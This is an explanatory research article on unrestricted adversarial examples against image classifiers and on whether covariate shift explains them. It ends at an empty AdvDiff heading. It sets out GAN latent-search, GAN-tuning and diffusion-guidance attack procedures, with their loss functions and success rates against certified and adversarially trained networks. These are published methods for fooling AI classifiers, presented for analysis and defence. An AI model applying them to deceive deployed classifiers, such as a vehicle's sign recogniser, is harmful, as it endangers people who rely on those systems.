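# Unrestricted adversarial examples and covariate shift: why attacks without a norm bound still depend on the input distribution

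## What unrestricted adversarial examples and covariate shift are

An adversarial example is an input that people find easy but a machine-learning model gets wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list, and most of it concerns very small changes. An attacker slightly alters the pixels of a correctly labeled photograph so that the classifier gives it a different label, even though it looks the same to a person. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped the requirement that the change be small. They defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people label easily and the classifier gets wrong, and they built such images from scratch with a generative model, a program that turns random numbers into pictures. They attributed the vulnerability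 to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs while the correct answer for each input stays the same.

That explanation is easy to accept and hard to test, partly because the distribution of inputs enters the subject at several different points.

### Training on an average, attacks inside a ball

A classifier f takes a list of pixel values x and returns a label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower its average error on a sample of labelled images, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples* that this procedure assumes the training and test images are drawn independently from one probability distribution, here called P. If the assumption holds, the average error on held-out test images is a fair estimate of the error on new draws from P. The procedure does not control the error on images from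 other sources. It also does not control where under P the errors lie, because it lowers only the average error.

A norm-bounded attack searches near a known image for one that the classifier mislabels. The attacker picks a norm, which measures the distance between two images: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker also picks a bound, epsilon (ε), which is the radius of the ball to search. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives an L∞ bound of 8/255 as the usual choice for CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, so each colour value may move by up to eight steps on a scale of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under such an attack. Nobody can check every point in the ball, so researchers run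 a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly after all of them. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might lower it.

Two defences against norm-bounded attacks are common. Adversarial training generates attack images against the model as it learns and trains it on them. A certified defence provides a proof that no perturbation smaller than a stated size can change the model's prediction on a given image, but the proof doesn't cover larger perturbations.

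The input distribution matters even when attacks have a norm bound. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the usual robustness score takes the worst case over perturbations but averages over starting images, which come from the data distribution. They add that the bound makes labelling easier, because an image very near a labelled photograph can be given the same label. Without the bound, a person has to look at the image to label it, which is why Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, left the labels to human judges in a contest of the same name.

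### The two definitions

Song and colleagues define both kinds of example in set notation. Let I be the set of all digital images and O the subset that people can label. An oracle o gives the true label of each image in O; in practice, this is the label that human labelers agree on. The classifier f returns a label for every image in I, including television static. Let T be a set of test images in O.

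- Norm-bounded: Aₚ = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }
- Unrestricted: Aᵤ = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

An image belongs to Aₚ if people can label it, the classifier gets it wrong, and it lies within ε of a test image that has the same true label and that the classifier gets right. Aᵤ keeps only the first two requirements, so it contains all of Aₚ. It also contains pictures far from anything in T and ordinary test photographs that the classifier gets wrong. A certificate that rules out members of Aₚ around an image therefore does not rule out the rest of Aᵤ, and Song and colleagues note that fooling a certified classifier with an unrestricted example does not break its certificate.

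Their illustration is a stop sign. One attacker puts stickers or graffiti on a sign already standing at a junction. Another manufactures a new sign, perhaps smaller or in a different typeface, which drivers still read as a stop sign and a car's classifier does not. The new sign has no original from which to measure a distance. (The stickers fit the norm-bounded picture less well than the contrast suggests. Gilmer and colleagues remark that published sticker attacks are far from subtle, and count as small only if one counts altered pixels.)

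Later writers often use the term more narrowly. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reference image that the model classifies correctly. The altered version must keep the label people most often give the original and look about as unmodified to them as the original does. The paper explicitly excludes images made from scratch, such as those in Song's attack. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) likewise ties an unrestricted example to the meaning of an original image. Song's broader definition suits questions about distributions better because it requires no starting image and so leaves open where the images come from.

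### Covariate shift

A covariate is an input variable. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, if a sign classifier is trained on summer photographs and used in January, more of its inputs will contain snow, but the correct label for a stop sign will not change. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the cases researchers observe are distributed differently from the population they care about.

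With a fixed oracle, the second condition is easy to meet because p(y|x) puts all its probability on the single label o(x). An attack therefore leaves p(y|x) unchanged as long as its images have valid labels, meaning that people agree on the class the attacker intended. If those images are also distributed differently from P, they are covariate shift by definition. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) classifies them this way, listing images from standard gradient-based attacks alongside corrupted and naturally different data. But calling them covariate shift does not establish whether the classifier errs because the images are unfamiliar or for some other reason that would also apply to familiar images.

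Song and colleagues do not settle whether adversarial examples are a form of covariate shift. They mention the idea in their conclusion and apply it to both norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks, because empirical risk minimisation guarantees nothing on a different distribution. Their mathematical analysis instead assumes that a classifier's score is nearly linear in its inputs, so that many tiny changes add up. Serban and colleagues had a reason to doubt the covariate shift description, since the common techniques for reducing covariate shift in deep networks do not help against adversarial examples. That evidence seems weaker than it first looks, because even if the description is right, a remedy for accidental shifts may well fail against a shift that an attacker chose for its effect.

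Computer-vision researchers sometimes use "covariate shift" in a narrower sense. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) uses it for changes of style, lighting or camera while the subject stays the same. The statistical meaning is the relevant one here, since Song's paper cites Shimodaira.

### Reweighting the errors

Suppose test images come from a new distribution Q. Let 1[f(x) ≠ o(x)] equal 1 where the classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right. The two error rates are

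err(P) = Σ P(x) · 1[f(x) ≠ o(x)]

err(Q) = Σ Q(x) · 1[f(x) ≠ o(x)]

with the sum running over all images that people can label. The same indicator appears in both lines because the true labels have not moved, which is the part of the definition that does the work. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives

err(Q) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · 1[f(x) ≠ o(x)]

So the error under Q is the error under P with each image weighted by Q(x)/P(x). *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) states the general form of this identity, which requires that Q put weight only where P does. Where Q(x) is positive and P(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined and the image drops out of any average over P, so test images from P cannot show how the classifier performs there, no matter how many are used.

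Shimodaira used the same ratio to fit models. Weighting the observations by the ratio is the best choice in large samples when no setting of the model's parameters matches the truth, but the ordinary unweighted fit is best when some setting does. Similarly, a classifier that agrees with the oracle everywhere has zero error under every Q, so a shift can increase error only by putting more probability on inputs the classifier gets wrong.

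Suppose a classifier is wrong on every image in some region R and right everywhere else, and R holds 1% of the training distribution P. The classifier's error is then 1%. If an attacker draws images only from R, keeping their relative proportions, the attacker's distribution Q has a ratio Q(x)/P(x) of 100 in R and 0 outside it, and the error rises to 100 × 1% = 100%. The classifier and the labels are unchanged, and P could have produced every image the attacker uses. If the ratio could not exceed B, the error under Q would be at most B times the error under P. For example, an attacker who could make the images in R at most ten times as common could raise the error only to 10%.

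Attackers do not keep to such a cap, which makes the statistics harder. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes that the ratio is bounded or known exactly. Wang and Goel, who study prediction guarantees rather than attacks, give an example of how large the ratio can get. In it, P is uniform on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and Q is a mixture that draws from P with probability 1 − θ and from a small corner cube of side r with probability θ. Inside the corner the ratio is 1 − θ + θ/r^d. With ten dimensions, r = 0.1 and θ = 0.05 (numbers chosen here for illustration), the corner holds one ten-billionth of P and the ratio is about 500 million, although P and Q differ on only 5% of their probability. A classifier that is wrong only in the corner has an error of one in ten billion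 under P and 5% under Q. The identity still holds but is useless in practice, because one would need about ten billion test images from P to expect even one from the corner.

### New images or new proportions

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives nonzero probability. A shift can add inputs outside the support of P, or it can stay inside the support and change how probable those inputs are. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, illustrate both with cats and dogs. In their in-support case, 90% of the cats in the training images are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. These proportions reverse in use, but every combination of animal and setting occurred in training. Suppose, as the worst case, that the classifier uses only the setting. It is wrong on 10% of the training distribution, and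 the reversal makes those images nine times as common, so the error rises to 90%. In their out-of-support case, the training photographs were all taken in daytime and the classifier has to work at night, so reweighting its daytime errors cannot predict how it will perform.

In experiments with altered versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that models pre-trained on other data were much more robust to out-of-support shifts than models trained from scratch, but barely more robust to in-support shifts. The experiments involved no attacker, but they suggest that a defence that works on images outside the training distribution may do little for images that are rare within it.

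For images, the boundary of the support is blurry. Formally, the support includes any input with nonzero probability, and a little random camera noise gives nearly every grid of pixels a nonzero probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead ask whether an input could *reasonably* have come from the training distribution. To divide real datasets, they trained a second classifier to tell the two sources apart. Whether a stop sign in an odd typeface is new or merely rare depends on a similar judgement. The distinction shouldn't be relied on too heavily, because a region can lie inside the support and still be missed by every feasible test, as in the corner-cube example.

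### What a success rate measures

Aᵤ is empty only if the classifier agrees with the oracle on every image that people can label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about norm-bounded examples, that a definition comparing the prediction with the true label of the altered image makes sense only for imperfect classifiers. All real classifiers are imperfect, and one misclassified test photograph is enough to show that an unrestricted adversarial example exists, so its existence alone is not a discovery.

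In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified test images and hopes for a mistake. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculates the resulting error. A classifier with error rate r makes its first mistake after 1/r tries on average. If r is 2% and the attacker has 10,000 submissions, that takes about 50 tries, and the attacker then resubmits the same image 9,950 times, for a total error of 99.51%. To keep the total to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in ten thousand. The repetition breaks the assumption that test images are independent of one another, and Goodfellow argues that training for robustness to a shifted distribution would not stop the attack. Adversarial training can make the attack slightly more effective, because it often raises the error on unmodified images.

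A success rate is the share of attack inputs that the classifier gets wrong and, for unrestricted attacks, that people also label as the attacker intended. The test set attacker succeeds on 2% of the images drawn and on 100% of those kept. Both figures are correct, but each describes the classifier together with a procedure for producing candidates, and changing the procedure can completely change the result. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The designers had trained this defence to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a scale of 1. Its accuracy was 0% against an attack that rewrote the background pixels and left the digit readable. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries. Both attacks start from an existing digit but exceed the bound on pixel changes.

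### Three senses of "depends on the input distribution"

The phrase can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

In the *shift sense*, a classifier fails because test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs. Song and colleagues make this claim. Testing it requires knowing where the attack images lie relative to P, and whether the classifier also fails on equally unusual images that were not optimised to fool it.

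In the *search sense*, the attacker's source of candidates determines which errors are found. For example, a search using a generative model trained on faces will find errors on faces. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how freely they can choose inputs: some must make an undetectable change to a given image, some may change it in any way that preserves its content, and others may submit any input. They add that any procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and retrain on. If the procedure does depend on the model, the distribution changes whenever the model changes. The search sense can hold without the shift sense, as when an attacker samples from P itself and keeps the inputs the model gets wrong.

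In the *data sense*, the distribution on which people train and test a model limits how robust the model can become, whoever attacks it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prepared the same images at several resolutions and found that L2 attacks succeed with less distortion as the number of pixels grows. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Their evidence, like much of the best evidence in the data sense, is norm-bounded, and it carries over to unrestricted attacks in one direction only. Because Aₚ lies inside Aᵤ, a proof that norm-bounded examples must exist also proves that unrestricted ones must exist, but a proof that a model can avoid norm-bounded examples doesn't show whether it can avoid those outside the norm balls.

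## Attacks that search a generative adversarial network

An attacker who doesn't start from an existing image needs another source of images whose correct labels are known in advance. Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learn to produce images by competing. Their 2018 attack became the model for most later ones, although a conference reviewer of their paper pointed out that others had already used GANs to generate web domain names that evade a detector. The attack is fully unrestricted, except in an optional version that adds a small norm-bounded change at the end.

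### The generator

The first network, the generator g, turns a latent code z, a list of random numbers, into an image. The second, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and learns to tell them apart. Training adjusts the generator to make its images harder for the discriminator to distinguish from real ones. If this worked perfectly, the generated images would follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator could do no better than chance.

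A plain GAN gives no control over what its images show. Odena, Olah and Shlens added this control in *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016) by giving the generator a class label y along with the noise z. The training objective of their AC-GAN has two parts, one for judging whether an image is real and one for judging its class. In the version that Song and colleagues used, an auxiliary classifier c learns the classes from real labelled images, and the generator's loss rises when c fails to classify a generated image as y. When the training images are handwritten digits, setting y to 3 and varying z produces different handwritten 3s.

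The class objective also shifts the distribution of generated images. *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution* (Shu, Bui and Ermon) showed that an AC-GAN produces too few images near the boundary between classes, because those are hard for the auxiliary classifier to classify. An AC-GAN trained on MNIST may never generate a 1 with serifs, since serifs make a 1 look more like a 2 or a 7. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019) adds that each class can end up with a narrower support than it has in the data even when the generator matches the overall distribution of images. The generator's images are therefore already shifted before any attack begins, but the shift favours images that are easy to classify, so it is unlikely to cause classifiers to fail on its own.

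### The search

For example, an attacker might want an image that people see as a 3 (the source class yₛ) but the target classifier f labels as an 8 (the target class yₜ).

1. Draw a starting code z⁰, with each of its m coordinates taken from a standard normal distribution, and set z = z⁰.
2. Generate the image g(z, yₛ) and compute the loss L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.
3. Change z a little in the direction that lowers L. Repeat for 100 to 500 steps, leaving yₛ and both networks as they are.
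4. If f now returns yₜ, keep the image. If not, throw it away and start again from a new z⁰.
5. Show the image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and take the majority label as the true one.

The three parts of the loss are

L₀ = −log p(f(g(z, yₛ)) = yₜ)

L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰|, ε)

L₂ = −log p(c(g(z, yₛ)) = yₛ)

L₀ falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong answer. L₁ penalises any coordinate that moves more than ε from its starting value, so that different starting codes lead to different final images. This ε measures distance in the latent code, not in pixels. L₂ is lower for images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to the source class. An untargeted version changes L₀ so that any wrong answer lowers it.

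The optional noise adds ε_attack · tanh(τ) to the pixels, where τ is an array of numbers that the search adjusts together with z. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than ε_attack, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets. This version adds a norm-bounded attack to a generated image. Song and colleagues note that the ordinary norm-bounded attack is a special case of their framework, in which the "generator" looks up test images.

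In every attack on MNIST, λ₂ was 0, so the auxiliary classifier played no part in the search. The digit kept its class only because the generator had received the label yₛ and because L₁ pulled the code back towards its starting point. Because of the restart in step 4, workers saw only images that the classifier had already assigned to a class other than yₛ. The reported success rate is therefore the share of those images that people assigned to yₛ, and it excludes any codes that the search discarded.

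### Results against certified and adversarially trained classifiers

Song and colleagues first attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier, they made 1,000 untargeted images per digit without adding noise. Workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. The certificates prove that no attack with an L∞ bound of 0.1 can succeed on more than 35.0% of images for the first classifier or 5.8% for the second.

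The two percentages have different denominators. The 5.8% is the share of given digits for which the proof fails. The 88.8% is a share of images selected for having fooled the classifier, so it does not mean that the classifier would get 88.8% of generated digits wrong.

The rates also vary widely by digit. They are above 96% for images meant as 8s but only 48.3% and 57.3% for images meant as 1s. So in about half of the images meant as 1s, the search had changed or spoiled the digit, and the classifier was not clearly mistaken.

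The second group of target classifiers had undergone adversarial training. It covered MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers taken from the street) and CelebA (celebrity faces that the classifier had to label male or female). The experiment used 100 targeted images for each pair of source and target classes. The table gives percentages. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard norm-bounded attack that takes repeated small steps inside the norm ball.

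| Dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD success | Generated images, no noise | Generated images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

Song and colleagues warn against comparing the columns directly, because the PGD attacks were untargeted and had to stay inside the norm ball. A reviewer of their paper called the test itself unfair to the defences, whose designers had only promised protection against small changes. The reviewer is right that the test shouldn't count against the defences' reputation, but this matters less for explaining why the classifiers fail.

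The workers could answer "N/A" for illegible images, and their majority vote matched the official label on 99.6% of real MNIST digits. On the attack images, all five workers agreed only about half the time. An image counted as a valid 4 if three of the five called it a 4, which is a loose reading of the requirement that people label it easily. Requiring unanimity would have lowered the success rates considerably.

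Song and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get the same result by raising the norm bound. With the bound at 0.31 for the first certified classifier and 0.2 for the second, PGD reached success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%. Workers then saw an attack image beside a real one and had to pick out the fake. For the first classifier, they identified the PGD image 92.9% of the time and the generated image 76.8% of the time. For the second, the rates were 87.6% and 78.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated images were harder to spot than the PGD images but still recognisable. One reviewer of the paper thought that MNIST exaggerated the difference, because a large perturbation makes the plain black background fuzzy while the digit stays legible, and suggested repeating the test on photographs.

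### Why no certificate breaks

The certificates cover only images within 0.1 of a certified test image, so every valid image that the attack finds must be farther away than that. Running the certification method on a misclassified generated image could at most prove that the classifier gives nearby images the same wrong answer.

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) measured the distances for a similar attack of their own. They picked ten generated digits that looked much like training images and found an L∞ distance of about 0.84 to the nearest training image, more than eight times the certified radius. This distance explains why the attack doesn't contradict the certificates, but it is poor evidence that the digits are unusual. MNIST strokes are nearly white on black, so shifting a stroke by one pixel can change a pixel value by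 almost 1. Two ordinary 3s by different writers are usually about that far apart.

### The argument from linearity

The attack paper bases its analysis on near-linearity, a familiar explanation of norm-bounded attacks. Suppose a classifier decides between two classes using a score s(x) that is roughly linear in the n pixel values, s(x) ≈ wᵀx + b. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, changes the score by about ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If those absolute values average 1, the change is about ε · n. With thousands of pixels, a tiny ε is enough to change the decision.

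Song and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the generator and classifier combined. If the score s(g(z, y)) is roughly linear in z, moving each of the m latent coordinates by ε changes it by about ε · m. They assume an ideal generator that always produces a legitimate image of class y, so the label is still correct after the move and the classifier makes a real error.

They also assume that f(g(z⁰, y)) = y for *all* starting codes z⁰. Taken literally, this rules out the conclusion, because the code at the end of the search is also a possible starting code. The sensible reading is that the classifier is right for nearly all randomly drawn codes. But that assumes the classifier works well on the generator's distribution, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it fails because the distribution has changed.

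If an attack moves each of 128 latent coordinates by 0.1, and the weights have an average size of 1 (numbers chosen for illustration), the score changes by 12.8. But the new code's probability density, under the normal distribution that codes are drawn from, will typically be within a factor of about six of the old one's. The generator could therefore have produced the attack image by chance, and the search is necessary only because codes that fool the classifier are a small fraction of all codes. If the generator also reproduced the training distribution perfectly, the classifier would be failing on images within the support of its own training distribution. The only remaining shift would be the attacker's preference for some of those images over others.

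Real generators sometimes draw the wrong thing, so an appendix to the paper considers whose fault a disagreement is likely to be. For a random matrix with m inputs and n outputs, independent entries and no entry larger than K, it proves that moving every input by at most ε changes the outputs on average by no more than

4εK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ))/n) + εKm

with probability 1 − δ. The bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs, so the generator should be the steadier of the two. When the classifier's answer differs from the requested class, the classifier is then more likely to be wrong. The authors admit that the assumptions are strong, and nobody would expect the entries of a trained network's derivative matrix to be independent. A comparison of two upper bounds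 also can't establish which quantity is larger. The workers' labels are better evidence for the conclusion, and they support it for every digit except the 1s made against the first certified classifier, where fewer than half were valid.

The paper does not test the covariate shift explanation. None of its experiments measures how far the attack images are from the training distribution, or whether that distance is related to the errors.

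### The missing control

Let G be the distribution of images the generator produces from random codes, and A the distribution of images the search keeps. The total rise in error over the training distribution P splits into two parts:

err(A) − err(P) = [err(G) − err(P)] + [err(A) − err(G)]

The first bracket is the effect of the generator's own shift, and the second is the effect of the search. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, err(P) is 1.6%. Among images with valid labels, err(A) is 100% because the search keeps only images that the network misclassifies. The split between the two effects therefore depends on err(G), which Song and colleagues do not report. Anyone with the trained networks could have measured it by generating some images without a search, having people label them and running the classifier. The covariate shift explanation would look strong if err(G) were 60%,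 but if it were 2%, nearly all of the increase in error would come from the search.

There was some reason to expect a shift, because the authors trained the generator on every partition of each dataset but the classifiers only on the training partition. They assumed that an attacker can collect plenty of images. The difference probably matters little for MNIST, because the classifiers also do well on the test partition. But SVHN has 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra ones, so the classifier was trained on only about 12% of the images used to train the generator.

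Other researchers have since measured err(G) or something close to it, mostly for unrelated reasons and with ordinary classifiers. None of the figures below involves an attack.

The closest match comes from Dunn and colleagues, who tested the Kolter and Wong classifier on digits from a GAN before tuning the GAN to attack it. Misclassifications happened "vastly less frequently" than after tuning, though the paper gives no rate. Workers confirmed the intended digit in only 66% of the images counted as misclassified. The other 34% were therefore the generator's errors, so any measurement of err(G) without human labels will be too high.

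In *How good is my GAN?*, Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) trained a classifier on real MNIST digits. It scored 99.3% on real test images and 99.2% on generated ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 92.8% on real images to between 80.7% and 87.3% on images from the better GANs, and to 58.2% on images from an older design. They treat the drop as a measure of poor image quality rather than classifier error, but the two are hard to separate without human labels.

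Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, used the same task that Song and colleagues attacked, classifying faces as male or female. They trained a separate GAN on each class, so each image's intended label was known. A classifier trained on real faces labelled 97.9% of real test faces correctly and did better on the shifted images, agreeing with the intended label on 98.2% to 99.8% of the images from five kinds of GAN. On bedrooms and kitchens, however, accuracy dropped from 98.2% on real images to between 84.2% and 94.1% on generated ones, perhaps because the generated images were worse.

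The same study found a large shift when it reversed the test, training networks on generated faces and testing them on real ones. These networks detected smiles in 55.8% to 65.3% of real test faces, compared with 92.4% for identical networks trained on real faces. The GANs had lost much of the variety in the data, especially at the edges of each class. A classifier trained on their output therefore fails on the real faces they don't cover, although one trained on real faces still handles the generated ones. So a distribution can shift a lot by leaving out data without raising a classifier's error.

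*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested many classifiers with different designs and training settings on GAN images sampled without an adversarial search. It used each classifier's accuracy on these images, unadjusted, to predict its accuracy on real test images. The prediction explained about 80% of the variation in real test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 92% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo dataset. If generated images were hard for classifiers simply because a GAN had made them, the predictions would be consistently too low.

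These results suggest that err(G) was small for MNIST and CelebA, and that the search caused most of the rise in error. Some doubt remains because most of the classifiers had no special defence. Adversarial training and certification might make a network more sensitive to the generator's quirks, and only the result from Dunn and colleagues is directly relevant to that case. Even if err(G) is small, the images found by the search could be far from P, because the search could have moved them away from it.

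### The same images given to other classifiers

The attack paper contains a partial test of that last possibility. If the attack images were unfamiliar to any network trained on MNIST, other networks should fail on them too. Song and colleagues took the images made against the adversarially trained MNIST network, removed those with invalid labels, and tested five other classifiers on the rest. The table shows each classifier's accuracy in percent.

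| Classifier | Real test images | Attack images, no noise | Attack images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (certified) | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Kolter and Wong (certified) | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

The attacked network scored 0% on these images. Without noise, the other networks still scored between 77% and 95%. Even a network of the same design, trained on the same digits in the ordinary way, scored 95%. Most of the errors were therefore specific to the attacked network, and a shift that affects every classifier trained on P can't explain them by itself.

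Covariate shift might explain some of these errors. The error rates in the column without noise are five to ten times those on real test images. The ordinary ResNet's rate, for example, rises from 0.7% to 7.3%. The generated images could be somewhat unlike the data all the networks were trained on. Or, because the search looks for digits that one network gets wrong, it could tend to pick sloppy, ambiguous ones that are hard for any classifier, as a search through real test images would. Testing the same five networks on generated digits not selected by the search would also have helped distinguish these explanations. The column with noise is weaker evidence on this point because it includes a norm-bounded perturbation of up to 0.3, and such perturbations are known to transfer between networks.

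Dunn and colleagues found a similar pattern, with one exception. Four other networks misclassified between 9% and 20% of the images made against the Kolter and Wong classifier, but a fifth misclassified 61%. The fifth network, trained to withstand L∞ changes of 0.3, also misclassified between 48% and 68% of the images made against each of the other classifiers. It seems to have failed on these generated digits almost regardless of which classifier they targeted, as the covariate shift explanation predicts. That explanation may well hold for some classifiers but not others. Nobody checked the labels of the images in this comparison, so some of the errors may not be real.

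### Retraining the classifier, and retraining the generator

If a classifier fails because it never saw images like these, training it on some should help. A reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues suggested this, and Dunn and colleagues tried it. They trained an MNIST classifier on images that Song's attack produced during training, and within 300 training steps the attack had largely stopped working. The generator in this attack never changes, so the search covers a fixed range of images, which the classifier can learn. Later researchers trained classifiers on variations from StyleGAN, a more controllable type of GAN.

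Dunn and colleagues' own attack changes the generator instead of the code. They take a GAN trained in the usual way and train it further, with an extra reward for images that the target classifier gets wrong. The tuned generator then turns any random code into a candidate attack image without further search. Against the Kolter and Wong classifier, workers confirmed the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled it. Retraining the classifier did not stop this attack. In each round, they added 80,000 attack images to the training data, trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right, and then tuned a fresh copy of the original GAN against it. After thirty rounds, the new generator still had a success rate above 80%. Learning one shifted distribution gave little protection against the next, as expected for an attack that depends on the defender's model.

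On balance, tuning a GAN to produce misclassified images seems to move its images at least slightly away from real ones, which is the best evidence in the GAN experiments that the attack itself creates a shift. When Dunn and colleagues trained a GAN from scratch to be both realistic and deceptive, the two goals pulled the generator's parameters in nearly opposite directions. The conflict was milder when they started from a GAN that already produced realistic digits. In side-by-side comparisons, workers judged the misclassified image more realistic 41% of the time when it came from the untuned GAN and 24% of the time after tuning, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. Tuning made almost no difference in a second test, in which workers had to find one generated digit among ten. They missed it 53% of the time before tuning and 50% after.

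In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) took nearly the opposite view of a similar method. They object that Song's attack is still constrained by its input noise, and they adapt a trained GAN to produce adversarial images from any code. They describe the resulting distribution as very close to that of real data. If so, the classifier's errors would lie among ordinary images, and covariate shift would explain little. But Dunn and colleagues point out that this work assumes every generated image keeps its intended label, whereas their own workers rejected a fifth. Looking realistic is also a much weaker property than having the same distribution as real data.

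The drift is easier to see in photographs. Dunn and colleagues tuned BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet, and within 40 steps more than 99% of its images fooled the target classifier. In the harder targeted version, the generator's Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, typically fell from 70 to 12. At that level, the poor images may be as much to blame for a classifier's mistakes as flaws in the classifier. Later attackers replaced the GAN with diffusion models, which produce much better photographs.

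## Attacks that steer a diffusion model

A diffusion model builds an image over many small steps, so an attacker can alter the image at each step instead of searching for one good latent code. Some attackers generate a new picture from random noise, which is an unrestricted attack in Song's sense. Others add some noise to a real photograph and then remove it while changing the image, which fits the narrower definition that starts from a reference image. Neither group limits how much the final pixels may change, but the simplest form of the attack may still produce norm-bounded examples.

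### Making an image by removing noise

Developers train a diffusion model on mixtures of real images and random noise. At noise level t, the mixture is

xₜ = αₜ · x₀ + βₜ · noise

where x₀ is the original image. As t rises, the noise takes over until almost nothing of the picture is left. A neural network ε receives xₜ and learns to predict the noise in it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this, often for 20 to 50 steps. The early steps fix the layout and the later ones fill in detail.

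For a perfectly trained network, the noise prediction also gives the change in pixel values that raises the probability of the noisy image fastest, because −ε(xₜ, t)/βₜ equals ∇ log p(xₜ). Each step therefore moves the picture towards images that were common in the generator's training data, which may differ from the classifier's. Most models also accept a class name or caption y, and the same formula then gives ∇ log p(xₜ | y).

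### The guidance equation

Suppose the attacker wants an image that people see as class y and the target classifier f labels y′. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, write the early form of the attack as one equation. Rearranged, it says that each step follows the direction

∇ log p(xₜ) + ω [∇ log p(xₜ | y) − ∇ log p(xₜ)] + s ∇ log p_f(y′ | xₜ)

The first term keeps the image realistic. The bracketed term keeps the label y correct. By Bayes' rule it equals ∇ log p(y | xₜ), the direction in which class y becomes more probable under the generator, and ω sets its strength. The last term comes from the target classifier and produces the error. The guidance scale, s, sets its strength.

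Each term is the gradient of a logarithm, so their sum is the gradient of the logarithm of p(x) · p(y | x)^ω · p_f(y′ | x)^s. Compared with the unattacked generator, the attack multiplies the weight of every image by p_f(y′ | x)^s, up to a constant. With s = 1, this factor is 9,000 times as large for an image to which the classifier gives a 90% probability of y′ as for one to which it gives 0.01%. With s = 2, it is 81 million times as large. A classifier's probabilities are almost never exactly zero, so in theory the attack leaves the generator's support unchanged, although it can change the relative weights of images enormously.

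Collins and colleagues warn, however, that guidance departs from the process the model learned to reverse, so theory no longer guarantees where the steps will end. Guidance can also reach the target label without fooling the classifier. The easiest way to make a classifier output y′ is to generate an image that actually belongs to class y′, and only the middle term of the equation opposes that.

### AdvDiff and a count of its errors

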